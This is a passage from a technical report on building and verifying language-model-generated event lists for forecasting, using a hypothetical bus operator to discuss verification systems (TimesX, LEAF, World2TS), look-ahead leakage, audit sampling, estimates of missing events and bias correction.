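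The second was the department's weekly report on export sales, with a figure of 262,500 bales of cotton. The source address led to an error page, so the enricher searched for "cotton price official announcement". It found other pages, including some on the department's website, but the verifier could not confirm the figure on them, so the system discarded the event.

The third concerned a report about the Panama Canal. Its source address did not work either, but a new search found two other pages. One of them confirmed the effects of drought on the canal, and the system accepted the event with the new source. A dead link is therefore a poor reason to reject an event. However, the log has no record of a check on whether the drought's effects on the canal moved the price of cotton.

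The discarded event was also real. The weekly report from USDA (2024) gives net cotton sales of exactly 262,500 bales. The enricher's query mentioned neither export sales nor the figure, and a more specific query might have found the report. Losing one such event matters little for a test collection, but if the Marlhaven operator lost a real festival this way, the forecast for that day would be 400 passengers too low.

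Across TimesX, the synthesizer discarded about 32.2% of candidate events. Some of these were real, such as the cotton sales, so the figure does not measure how often the hypothesizer invented events.

The researchers also checked the dates of 50 randomly chosen events by hand. The system had 47 right, two one or two days late, and one a day early. Fifty events are too few for a precise error rate, and the check did not cover discarded events. It also seems to concern announcement dates, since its purpose was to prevent look-ahead leakage. In the researchers' example of a successful correction, the system moved a date from 18 February, when a news article reported on a study of drug costs, to 14 February, when the study appeared. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the system would get the day of a festival right.

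Building the event list with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.70 per series for each three-month period. At that price, a year of events for Marlhaven's single passenger series would cost about $2.80.

The operator could not use the hypothesizer unchanged, because next year's passenger numbers have no peaks to explain yet. An ordinary web search would have to supply the candidate events. Even for past years, starting from peaks can distort the estimated effect of a festival. Suppose 15 of last year's festivals brought 500 extra passengers each and five rainy ones brought only 100 each, for an average of 400. If the hypothesizer finds only the 15 festivals that produced a peak, the predictor will learn an effect of about 500.

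The enricher can also fill in missing details without a search if it classes them as "common knowledge", and the operator should remove this setting. The prompt's example, that Apple's first financial quarter runs from October to December, is harmless. But the model determines what counts as common knowledge, and if its training data covered the Herring Fair in earlier years, it might fill in the date from parametric memory.

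There is some evidence that a system like this improves forecasts. When the researchers replaced the events in an older collection, Time-MMD, with events from their own system, Gemini 2.0 Flash's forecast error fell by 7.3%. The new events may have been more relevant and more detailed as well as more accurate, so verification may account for only part of the improvement.

### Limiting the search to a time window

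The enricher gives the search engine a first and a last date for each search. For the cotton sales, these were 5 and 19 January 2024, a week on either side of the date the hypothesizer had proposed. This time-bounded search keeps out most later articles, which could reveal what happened next, and helps the search engine find pages about the right week's sales. If someone has edited a page since the period under study, TimesX tries to use an archived copy of the original.

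The time window is a weaker check on dates than *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* suggests by calling it a strong guarantee that they are valid. Search engines' date filters are unreliable, and the window depends on the date that the system is supposed to check. If the hypothesizer is wrong by a month, the pages that would correct it fall outside the window.

Planned events need a different search window. The Marlhaven council published its programme on 19 October 2026 for a fair on 12 June 2027. A search run in December 2026 that covers only the week on either side of the fair finds nothing, because those dates are still in the future. A search around 19 October finds the programme but would miss a cancellation in March 2027.

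For a live forecast, the search should run from before the event was announced to the present day. In a test on past data, it should end on the forecast date, so that a forecast made before the Festival of Fools was cancelled still includes the festival.

### Two agents that must agree

*LEAF*, a forecasting test from Google and the University of Virginia, covers weather, electricity, commodities, company shares and questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It relies on agreement between two fact-checking agents. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro searches for events, then two others, one running the same model and one running Claude 4.6 Sonnet, check each event separately.

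Both agents receive a description of the event and a reference date. They search for evidence, answer "true" or "false", and give the date on which the last detail in the description became public. LEAF keeps an event only if both agents answer "true" and give the same date.

Dating a whole record by its last-announced detail keeps a fair's attendance out of forecasts made before the fair, but it also delays information the operator already had. Giving each field its own announcement date would avoid this.

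A single leak can change a forecast greatly. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to forecast, as of June 2025, which of several leaders would leave office first, but its list of events included an article from September. The model gave the correct outcome a probability of 92% with the article and 0% without it. The fact-checking agent detected the date mismatch and removed the event.

The researchers hired 47 specialists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to audit 500 events, 100 from each of five subjects.

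| Result of the audit | Before the agents' check | After the agents' check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 305 (61%) | 405 (81%) |
| Events with look-ahead leakage | 43 (8.6%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Fabricated events | Not given | 8 (1.6%) |

The dates are those on which the information became public, so this audit also does not measure how often the agents got an occurrence date right. After the check, 95 dates were still wrong but only eight events leaked later information, which suggests that most of the wrong dates were too late. Accuracy varied greatly by subject, with correct dates for 92 of the 100 weather events but only 46 of the 100 electricity events.

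Five of the eight remaining leaks involved a gap of one day. The longest gap was 24 days, in a record stating that the American government had approved sales of certain computer chips to China, when the government issued the export licences more than three weeks after the record's date. A model could make the same mistake with a festival if it read that the council planned to approve a road closure and recorded that the council had approved it.

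The audit counted eight of the kept events as fabricated, but the specialists' comments describe several kinds of error. One record gave a fire-weather warning for Denver that the weather service had never issued, so it was strictly a fabrication. Another was mislabelled because it swapped two temperature outlooks for California. A third presented a New England electricity programme as upcoming, although the news was from the previous year and nobody had extended the programme. Both agents approved this third record, which was stale in much the same way as the one for the Jurilovca festival.

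Seven of the eight were weather events. The researchers point out that websites often replace local forecasts or archive them poorly, so an agent has little to check. Small festivals have the same problem, so 1.6% is probably too optimistic for Marlhaven.

The specialists also judged the search agent's explanations of why an event would affect the series. They accepted only 52 of 300, or 17.3%. One rejected explanation relied on the assumption that building more chip factories around the world would move the price of one type of memory chip. The researchers left the agent's explanations out of the forecasting tests. The Marlhaven operator should likewise estimate how many passengers a festival brings from past passenger numbers rather than from a model's explanation.

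### Did LEAF's check lose real events?

The two agents discarded about 32,000 of the 74,000 events they checked. The share discarded ranged from 24.0% for weather and 26.3% for electricity to 51.7% for medium-sized companies and 72.8% for commodities. Yet *LEAF* reports that none of the discarded events were valid.

Both statements can be true because the researchers counted a discarded event as a loss only if it was authentic and the search agent had dated it correctly. A real event that the search agent had misdated did not count, even if the agents could have corrected the date and kept the event. Such events may be common, since in the audit the search agent had misdated 39% of the events that LEAF kept.

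The finding is also based on only 40 discarded events, none of which met the definition of a loss. If 5% of all discarded events did meet it, the check would have wrongly discarded about 1,600 valid events, yet a random sample of 40 would still contain none of them about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

LEAF probably discarded many events because it requires both agents to give the same date. If the council announced the Herring Fair on 19 October and the local paper reported it on the 20th, one agent could give the 19th and the other the 20th. LEAF would then discard the fair, even if both agents agreed that it was real and would take place on 12 June. This strictness suits a test collection, which needs clean records and can do without some events, but a bus operator needs to know about every festival. The operator could require agreement only on the occurrence date and use the later announcement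 date for tests on past data when the two differ slightly.

The discard rate is not a reliable sign of how good the candidate events were or how accurate the remaining list is. The agents discarded the smallest share of events in weather, where they also let through nearly all the fabrications.

### Adding a program and a human reviewer

*World2TS* divides the work between a language-model agent, an ordinary program and people. The agent chooses what to search for, reads the results and combines several reports of the same event into one record. The program runs the searches, checks that the records follow the schema and tracks the evidence. It also records whether each search ended because the agent judged the results sufficient, found nothing or reached its limit, and it reports failed searches separately, so users can see why a list is empty.

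The program also controls which series an event applies to. The agent writes a rule, such as one limiting a transport disruption to a particular city, and the program checks every series against it. Such a rule would keep Northern Ireland's holiday on 12 July out of a forecast for an English town. The program applies the rule exactly, but it cannot check whether the agent chose the right place.

People review the work twice. Before the search, they approve its scope, the periods it covers and the number of queries. Before publication, they check that the dates match the evidence, that each event applies to the right series, and that every causal claim in the records has support. If anyone changes the records after the second review, the approval lapses and the reviewers have to check them again.

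The finished collection has 1,159 events and 56,846 links between events and series. World2TS does not report how many errors the reviewers found, so it is hard to tell how much they improved the records. The reviewers presumably relied on the rules for most of the links, since there are too many to examine closely. Marlhaven is much easier to check, because someone who knows the town could review 24 proposed festival days in a morning.

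Like TimesX, World2TS partly selects events by their effect, since it proposes a public holiday only if the series moved around that date. It also compares how much a series changed around each event with how much it changed around a similar date without one. In the transport data, only some events stood out clearly, which is another reason not to delete every festival day without a clear change.

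The three systems catch different errors.

| Kind of error | TimesX | LEAF | World2TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | Looks for a quotation for each fact | Discards the event if either agent answers "false" | Has people compare the record with its evidence |
| Stale event | Can miss a cancellation outside its time window | Approved at least one item of old news | Depends on whether the agent or a reviewer notices |
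| Misdated event | Records occurrence and announcement dates separately | Checks mainly when the information became public | Keeps the reason for each date for reviewers to check |
| Mislabelled event | Checks each fact separately | Gives one verdict on the whole description | Applies rules for place and has people review them |
| Missed event | Searches again for unexplained peaks | Searches in several rounds | Adjusts later searches to what it has found |
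| Look-ahead leakage | Limits searches and uses announcement dates | Dates the event by its last detail | Publishes one date per event, so later details can slip in |

For Marlhaven, the most useful combination is TimesX's quotation for each fact, the two separate dates, and a final check by a local reviewer. A second language model adds less, especially if it reads the same pages as the first.

### Verifiers that read the same page

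In LEAF, the model that proposes the events is also one of the two that check them. The other, Claude, is from a different company, but both search the web and could find the same false poster. TimesX uses Gemini models in all its main roles.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of models adds when its members make similar mistakes. Each of their ten judges was a language model that graded other models' answers. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result:

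equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.21 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Two such judges are equivalent to about 1.7. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, much like the models that Kim and colleagues compared.

*FinVeriQA* (2026) tested what happens when the evidence itself is wrong by altering numbers in the documents that a system used to answer financial questions. It measured the rate of silent errors, meaning wrong answers that the system did not flag. With unaltered documents, the rate was 50% under every method of checking. With all the evidence altered, the rate rose to 100% without a check and to 65% when the check used the same evidence. When the check used evidence of independent origin, the rate fell to 23%, presumably because the altered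 numbers no longer matched. The model's repeated answers agreed with one another as often as before, even when every answer was wrong.

A second checker can also reduce accuracy if it is much weaker than the first. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combined language models, including Qwen3, with a smaller model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the smaller model could overrule Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts on scientific claims but overturned 133 right ones.

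Several pages can also amount to a single source. CAI's *U.S. EXPORT SALES* (2024), a page on a trade association's website, repeats the American government's sentence about the 262,500 bales word for word. It offers no independent evidence that the figure is right, so a verifier should not count it as a second source. But a verifier could have used it to check the event in TimesX, because it shows what the original report said even if nobody can open the original.

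Suppose 10% of the festival notices on each of two websites are false. If the sites make their errors independently, both will be wrong about the same festival 1% of the time. If one copies the other, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%. A program can look for copying by comparing the wording, pictures and unusual mistakes, and group the matching pages. It cannot detect every case, since two newspapers may rewrite the same press release in different words.

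### Events with one page or none

According to its description, TimesX rejects an event unless a second source confirms its date. The system in the cotton log was less strict and accepted the crop report after reading one article. If the operator enforced the two-source rule, the verified list would contain mostly large events. A concert by a famous band would easily pass, but the Herring Fair would be rejected whenever the council's programme was the only page about it.

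TimesX did find events for less popular subjects, collecting an average of 31 for each of five rare diseases over about two and a half years. But a village fair may not attract the news coverage or official reports that an outbreak of a rare disease does.

The number of sources matters less than who published them. The organiser's own page for the right year should be enough to accept a festival. Without one, the operator could require two pages that did not copy each other, or phone to check.

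Some real festivals have no page, or none that a search can find. A verifier should then report that it found no evidence, not that it found evidence against the event. Models often confuse the two. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 33.7% of the claims that the scientific literature supported, and Llama 3.1 did so for 24.0%. The search may have caused some of these errors, because the models saw only five sentences for each claim. Mistral approved claims too readily. It approved 179 that lacked enough evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3, and recognised only 27% of the claims that the literature contradicted, compared with 80% for Qwen3. An operator could therefore expect to lose more real festivals with Qwen3 as the verifier and to accept more false ones with Mistral.

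How a program treats missing evidence can matter more than which model it uses. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested this with academic references, some of them faulty. Each reference was looked up in three databases, and the table compares rules for when to flag it as suspicious based on the results.

| Rule for flagging a reference | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
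| Fewer than half the databases confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| No database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| No database has a match, or the evidence contradicts the reference | 82.0% | 5.1% |

The last rule flags nearly as many faulty references as the first and far fewer sound ones. Most of the difference comes from looking for contradictions. Marlhaven's open search found 11 festival days outside the council's calendar, of which five were real and six were false. If the same rates applied to those days, both rules would flag about five of the false ones, but the first would also flag about four of the real ones and the last probably none.

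Festivals are harder to check than academic papers because databases cover them less completely, and there is rarely any evidence that an invented festival does not exist. A bus operator therefore needs a third list, besides the accepted and rejected events, for festivals that the verifier could neither confirm nor contradict. The operator should check these by telephone. Until then, it can keep a spare bus available on those days instead of ignoring the festivals or treating them as certain.

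### Cancellations after the check

A verifier that looks only for supporting evidence can approve a cancelled festival. If, in March 2027, the council cancels the Herring Fair planned for 12 June but leaves the programme online, a search for "Herring Fair 12 June 2027" will still find the programme, with the expected date and text that can be quoted as support. A verifier that stops searching once it is confident can therefore miss the cancellation. The operator should treat "the fair is still going ahead" as a separate claim and search for evidence against it, using words such as "cancelled", "postponed" and "new date".

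The operator also has to repeat the search, because a search in December cannot find a notice published the following March. They should keep earlier results, with their dates, for later tests of past forecasts.

The best time for the last check is just before the operator's deadline for changing the buses. On Wednesday 10 March, the football league moved the match scheduled for Saturday 13 March to 6 April. A check on Monday would have missed the change, but one on Thursday would have found it. If the drivers' rota for Saturday closes on Thursday evening, the program should run its last check that afternoon. If the rota closes a week ahead, the change comes too late to cancel the extra buses, but the operator can still add the match to the forecast for 6 April.

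## Measuring the error rate and deciding what to use

Some wrong records will get through even with a verifier and a last check before each deadline. The operator needs to know roughly how many, and has to measure this on its own list because error rates from other people's lists are a poor guide. Even within the LEAF audit, accuracy varied greatly between subjects. The operator then has to decide what to do with the events it still cannot confirm.

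### Checking a sample by hand

Marlhaven's list is short enough to check completely. But suppose the operator belongs to a company that runs buses in 40 coastal towns and has 1,000 event records for next year. Checking them all would take weeks, so staff pick 50 at random and phone the organisers.

If 47 of the 50 are correct, the list's precision is probably near 94%, but a different 50 would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval shows how uncertain the result is. It comes from a method that should capture the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual textbook formula is

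p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share found and n is the size of the sample. Here it gives 87% to 101%, which is impossible.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this formula is unreliable even for large samples. When the true share is 0.5%, the interval captures it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples above 40, they recommend the simple fix of adding two successes and two failures before using the formula, which gives 83% to 98% for the bus company. They recommend the Wilson interval for smaller samples, but it also works well for larger ones, and here it gives 84% to 98%. The list could therefore contain about 20 to 160 wrong records.

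The same caution applies when every record in a sample is correct. If all 20 of 20 records are correct, the textbook formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. The interval also narrows slowly as the sample grows. Checking 200 records and finding 188 correct would narrow it to 90% to 97%, about half the width for four times as many calls.

A simple random sample can contain very few large events, which matter most for the buses. Suppose 100 of the company's records describe large events and 900 describe small ones. Fifty random records would include only about five large events, so the staff draw 25 from each group instead. They find that 24 of the large events and 20 of the small ones are correct. Each large event in the sample stands for four records and each small one for 36, so the estimated precision of the list is (24 × 4 + 20 × 36) ÷ 1,000,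 or 81.6%. The unweighted figure, 44 out of 50 or 88%, is too high because large events are overrepresented in the sample.

The staff should also count each kind of error separately. The rate for each kind is even less certain than the total error rate. If two of 50 randomly chosen records are fabricated, the interval for the share of fabricated events is 1% to 13%.

People who check events also make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) studies audits in which two people check each item and an expert settles some of the cases. Its method uses the expert's answers to correct the rest of the audit. In simulations and a test with Wikipedia comments, this gave a root mean square error 10% to 17% lower than using the expert's answers alone, provided the ordinary checks contained useful information. The expert also needs to review some cases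 on which the two checkers agree, because both can make the same mistake. For example, if two clerks read festival dates from web pages, a manager should phone to confirm most of the dates on which they differ and a few, chosen at random, on which they agree.

### Estimating how many events are missing

Checking the listed events cannot reveal events the model missed, and checking random unlisted days is slow. If six of Marlhaven's 345 unlisted days are festival days, there is a 39% chance that a random sample of 50 unlisted days will contain none of them.

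Two independent lists offer a shortcut, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one list has 14 real festival days and another has ten, with seven in common. The second list contains half of the first list's days, so it probably contains about half of all festival days. Since it has ten, there should be about 20 in all:

estimated total = 14 × 10 ÷ 7 = 20

The lists contain 17 different days between them, so about three are missing from both. The estimated total of about 20 days is rough because the numbers are small. One more shared day would lower it to 17.5, and one fewer would raise it to 23.3.

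*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies this kind of method to deaths in Gaza, sets out four assumptions. The population must stay the same between lists, every member must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists must be independent, and the matching between them must be free of errors. Festival lists can violate all four assumptions.

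Dependence between sources usually makes the estimate too low. Large festivals tend to appear in every source, and a web search may find the council's calendar and copy it. In the earlier comparison, the calendar had 13 correct days and the open search had 18, including all 13 from the calendar. The formula gives 13 × 18 ÷ 13 = 18, which suggests that the search missed nothing, but Marlhaven has 20 festival days. The estimate can be too high when sources specialise, because a list that covers mainly sport will share few events with one that covers mainly music.

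False and duplicate records also inflate the estimated total. If four of the 14 days on the first list are fabricated and the seven shared days are real, the estimate should be 10 × 10 ÷ 7, or about 14, instead of 20. The operator should remove false events and match different names for the same festival before counting.

A second list from the same language model is a poor substitute for an independent one. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's repeated answers to estimate how many answers it could give but has not yet given. For Marlhaven, that would be the number of further festivals the model could list, which may leave out festivals missing from its training data and include some that don't exist. The council's road closure notices and a hand-built calendar like the Montreal operator's are more useful.

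With three or more lists, the operator can estimate how many events all the lists missed, using a formula from *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026). The formula squares the number of events that appear on exactly one list and divides the result by twice the number that appear on exactly two. If six festival days are on one list, six are on two and five are on all three, the estimate is 6² ÷ (2 × 6), or three missing days. The simplest version of the method assumes that missed events are as large as listed ones on average. Missed festivals are probably smaller, so multiplying the three missing days by 400 passengers would overstate the demand they bring.

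### Do peaks in passenger numbers reveal events?

The operator's own record of past demand is also useful for finding gaps in a list of past events. If demand peaked at 1,400 bus passengers on a Saturday with no listed event, the language model may have missed a festival. Peaks are a less reliable guide to which listed events to keep, although an event with no matching peak may seem irrelevant or false.

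Passenger numbers also rise by chance. Suppose passenger numbers on ordinary days are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. They will then exceed 1,200 on about eight of the year's 345 ordinary days. Suppose Marlhaven also has 100 small events a year, such as quiz nights and library talks, that bring no extra bus passengers. If these are spread randomly over the year, there is a 56% chance that at least one falls within a day of each peak. A program looking for causes would therefore match about four of the eight peaks to events that didn't cause them.

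Language models make this worse because they can supply an explanation for almost any pattern. In an experiment in *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a series and told it to explain the changes by "imagining real-world events that could cause them". Even a model searching for real causes can choose a poor match. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that matched news articles to movements in prediction markets. The model attributed a fall in the estimated chance of the cryptocurrency Ethereum reaching $6,000 to an article reporting that the price was flat, and it often reused this article for related markets, whichever way they had moved.

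People also guess at which events explain their data. *Low-Rank Robust Subspace Tensor Clustering for Metro Passenger Flow Modeling* (2024) matches peaks at several Hong Kong metro stations to a Lunar New Year fireworks display. For an unusual pattern at Hung Hom station, it suggests the end of a four-day event, "perhaps a conference", because a university is nearby. That guess is reasonable in an article, but a program that copied it into an event list might add an event that never happened.

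Keeping only events that match peaks exaggerates the effect of real festivals, and it can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose that, of the 100 small events, the operator keeps only those that fell on days with more than 1,000 passengers. About 50 remain, and those days average 1,080 passengers, so the predictor learns that a quiz night brings 80 people. Those 80 extra passengers are due to chance, because the operator used the passenger numbers both to choose the events and to measure their effect.

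*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, and statisticians also call it double dipping. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), warnings about it go back at least to the 1940s. *The random analyst* (2026) finds that it does harm when the choice depends on the same chance fluctuations that affect the result. Independent data avoid the problem. For example, if a peak in 2025 leads the operator to discover an annual beach race, the operator can use passenger numbers from the 2026 race to estimate how many people it brings.

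The operator should therefore treat a peak as a reason to look for evidence, and add an event only if a dated source confirms it. A rise at the right station and hour is much stronger evidence than a high total for the day. Toqué and colleagues compared Mondays in April 2017 at Montreal's Lucien-L'Allier station and found a concentrated rise in passengers on 10 April, as a nearby Def Leppard concert ended at 11 p.m. These checks can't be used for events in 2027.

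### What to do with a doubtful event

Suppose the operator has to decide about the 11 festival days that the open search found outside the council's calendar. Four would each bring 700 extra passengers if real, and the other seven would each bring 200. Two of the large ones and three of the small ones are real. The operator knows from past audits that about 5 in 11 such days are real, but not which ones.

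An empty place on a bus costs £1, and a passenger left without a place costs £4 in lost fares, refunds and complaints. Phoning an event's organiser costs £20 in staff time and is assumed, for simplicity, always to establish whether the event information is correct. The table shows what each choice would cost.

| Choice | Passengers without places | Empty places | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
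| Delete all 11 days | £8,000 | £0 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Weight every day by 5/11 | £4,364 | £1,000 | £0 | £5,364 |
| Phone about large events, delete small ones | £2,400 | £0 | £80 | £2,480 |
| Keep all 11 days | £0 | £2,200 | £0 | £2,200 |
| Phone about large events, keep small ones | £0 | £800 | £80 | £880 |
| Phone about all 11 | £0 | £0 | £220 | £220 |

Deleting doubtful events is the worst choice here, even though more than half of them are false. Extra places are worth providing whenever the chance that the event is real exceeds

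cost of an empty place ÷ (cost of an empty place + cost of a missing one) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 80%. Deleting all 11 days would then cost £2,000, and keeping them would cost £8,800.

Weighting means replacing the 1 in the festival feature with the estimated probability. A large event then adds 5/11 of 700, or 318 passengers, to the forecast. Over the 11 days, this forecasts 1,909 extra passengers when 2,000 arrive, which is close enough for a monthly fuel order. But on each day either all the extra passengers come or none do, so 318 extra places are too few if the festival is real and too many if it isn't. The operator should therefore use the probability to decide whether to send all the extra buses or none.

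The probability that an event is real should be estimated from checked records of the same type, such as events found only on the general web. The tests of stated confidence showed that a model's own "0.9" may not mean that nine in ten such events are real.

Sending only large events to a person makes sense when there are too many to check, but the table shows that the result depends on what happens to the small ones. Phoning about the large events and deleting the rest costs more than keeping everything without a single call. Very large events may not need the most attention either, since transport operators already understand and prepare for these, according to *A Bayesian Additive Model for Understanding Public Transport Usage in Special Events* (2018). A better rule takes account of both size and doubt. If p is the chance that an event is real, a call is worth up to

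number of extra passengers × the smaller of £4 × p and £1 × (1 − p)

If an event would bring 700 people and is 95% likely to be real, the expected loss from deciding without a call is £35, so the £20 call is worthwhile. If an event would bring 200 people and is 2% likely to be real, the expected loss is £16, which is less than the call costs, so the operator can leave the event out without checking.

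### Correcting the estimated effect

The operator can also use a checked sample to correct the estimate of how many passengers a festival brings. In the earlier example, errors in the list of past festivals reduced the estimate from 400 to 273, because only 70% of listed days were festivals and 1.7% of unlisted days were too. If the operator trains the predictor with 0.70 for listed days and 0.017 for unlisted days, instead of 1 and 0, the estimate becomes 273 ÷ (0.70 − 0.017), or 400. Statisticians call this regression calibration. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that it works for linear models, given enough data, but is only approximate for many others. The method also requires that the listing errors be unrelated to demand.

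A newer group of methods does not need that assumption. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of correct measurements with many machine-made ones, without assuming anything about how good the machine is. The simplest use is to estimate an average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

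estimate = λ × (average listed value on unchecked days) + average of (true value − λ × listed value) on checked days

Suppose the bus company wants to know the share of days with a festival across its 40 towns. Its list has festivals on 5.0% of unchecked days. On a random sample of days that staff check, the true share is 0.6 percentage points higher than the listed share. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 5.6%. Setting λ to 0 uses only the checked days, and a value in between can give the most precise estimate.

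The list still reduces the number of days the company needs to check by hand. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of hand checks needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true values that the machine-made values explain. For a list with 14 of Marlhaven's 20 festival days and six false ones, R² is about 0.47, so the company would need to check a little over half as many days as it would without the list.

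The effect of a festival needs a different version, because the errors are in the predictor's input. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call it "Predict-Then-Debias". The company would estimate the effect three times:

1. With the unchecked list, on the many days nobody has checked. Suppose this gives 273 passengers.
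2. With the same unchecked list, on the checked days only. This gives 275.
3. With the true events, on those same checked days. This gives 405.

The errors in the list lowered the estimate by 130 on the checked days, so the company adds 130 to 273 and gets 403. The checked days must include days that aren't on the list, since festivals the list missed also affect the result. The company can check a larger share of the listed days, where most festivals are, if it weights the results to correct for this.

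Kluger and colleagues tested the method on house prices, using satellite images to estimate night-time light and road density. Of 40,000 locations, 1,500 had accurate measurements. Estimates based on the uncorrected image data consistently overstated the effect of night-time light. The corrected estimate was about right on average and varied less than an estimate based only on the 1,500 locations.

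In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) ran a similar test with language models that sorted US congressional bills by topic. Changing the model or the prompt could change the size and even the direction of a statistical relationship. When the correction used people's labels for 250 of 5,000 bills, the 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. The topic was the outcome in this test rather than the input, but the correction works on the same principle.

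Design-based supervised learning corrects each item separately. Chew and Williams explain that it starts with a predicted value and, for each checked item, adds the prediction error divided by the chance of being checked. Suppose a festival day has a predicted festival value of 0.7 and a one-in-four chance of being checked. Its corrected value is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.9 if staff check it and 0.7 if they don't. Over many such days, the corrected values average ¼ × 1.9 + ¾ × 0.7 = 1, the true value for a festival day.

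These methods correct averages and effects, but the operator cannot use them to determine whether a particular event will happen. If the list wrongly includes a Lantern Parade tomorrow, a predictor with the corrected effect will add about 400 passengers, a larger error than the 273 it would have added with the uncorrected effect.

The corrections also depend on how the company chooses the days to check. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that all the methods they tested gave biased results when the chance of having a correct measurement depended on the missing value itself. This could happen if staff count only festivals whose organisers answer the phone, since organisers of large festivals are probably easier to reach. Song and colleagues also found that reusing a prediction model's training data for the correction made the intervals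 too narrow.

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose avoiding hand checks by making two measurements from separate parts of the data and using one to correct for errors in the other. In their application to a study of speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects of gendered language grew by 50% to 100%. The method needs the two sets of errors to be independent. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that this holds for different prompts or models, which share much of their training data, and recommend collecting a small checked sample instead.

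Their advice is safer for event lists because Canen and Enamorado's method also assumes that errors average out to zero, but a 0-or-1 feature can only be too low on a festival day and too high on an ordinary one. With two Marlhaven lists that each find 14 of the 20 festival days and add six false ones, the method would estimate an effect of about 586 passengers instead of 400, even if the errors were independent.

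### Monitoring the list

An audit describes the list only as it was that day, so the operator should repeat it when the language model, the prompt or the search service changes. The operator should also check every event about once a month, starting with those that would bring the most passengers, in addition to the last check before the deadline for changing the buses.

Each check needs a log entry. TimesX keeps the search queries, source addresses, access times and short quotations separately from the finished event list, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* describes. The Marlhaven operator should also save the name of the model and the exact prompt. With these entries, the operator can trace a run of errors to a particular website, prompt or model.

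The last measure is whether the events improve the forecasts. In TimesX, they did not help on their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error score of 0.670 with a description of the series and calendar information, and 0.674 when it also received events. The score fell to 0.650 only when it received events together with summaries of related series, perhaps because the summaries helped it judge the size of an event's effect.

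The operator can make the same comparison by saving two forecasts for every day, one with the event list and one without. Suppose the list for 2027 includes 14 of the year's 20 festival days, misses the other six and has six false ones, and the predictor adds 400 passengers for each listed day. If each empty place costs £1 and each missing place costs £4, the year's errors cost £12,000 with the list. Without it, the forecast would miss all 20 festivals, at a cost of £32,000. The list is therefore worth using, even though it is wrong on 12 days. A single month with one or two festivals could easily give the opposite result, so the operator should compare at least a full season.

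After the season, the operator can run a third forecast using the events that actually took place. If that forecast is accurate, the remaining errors came from the list, and better checking will help. If it is also wrong on festival days, the operator needs to improve the predictor's estimate of a festival's effect.
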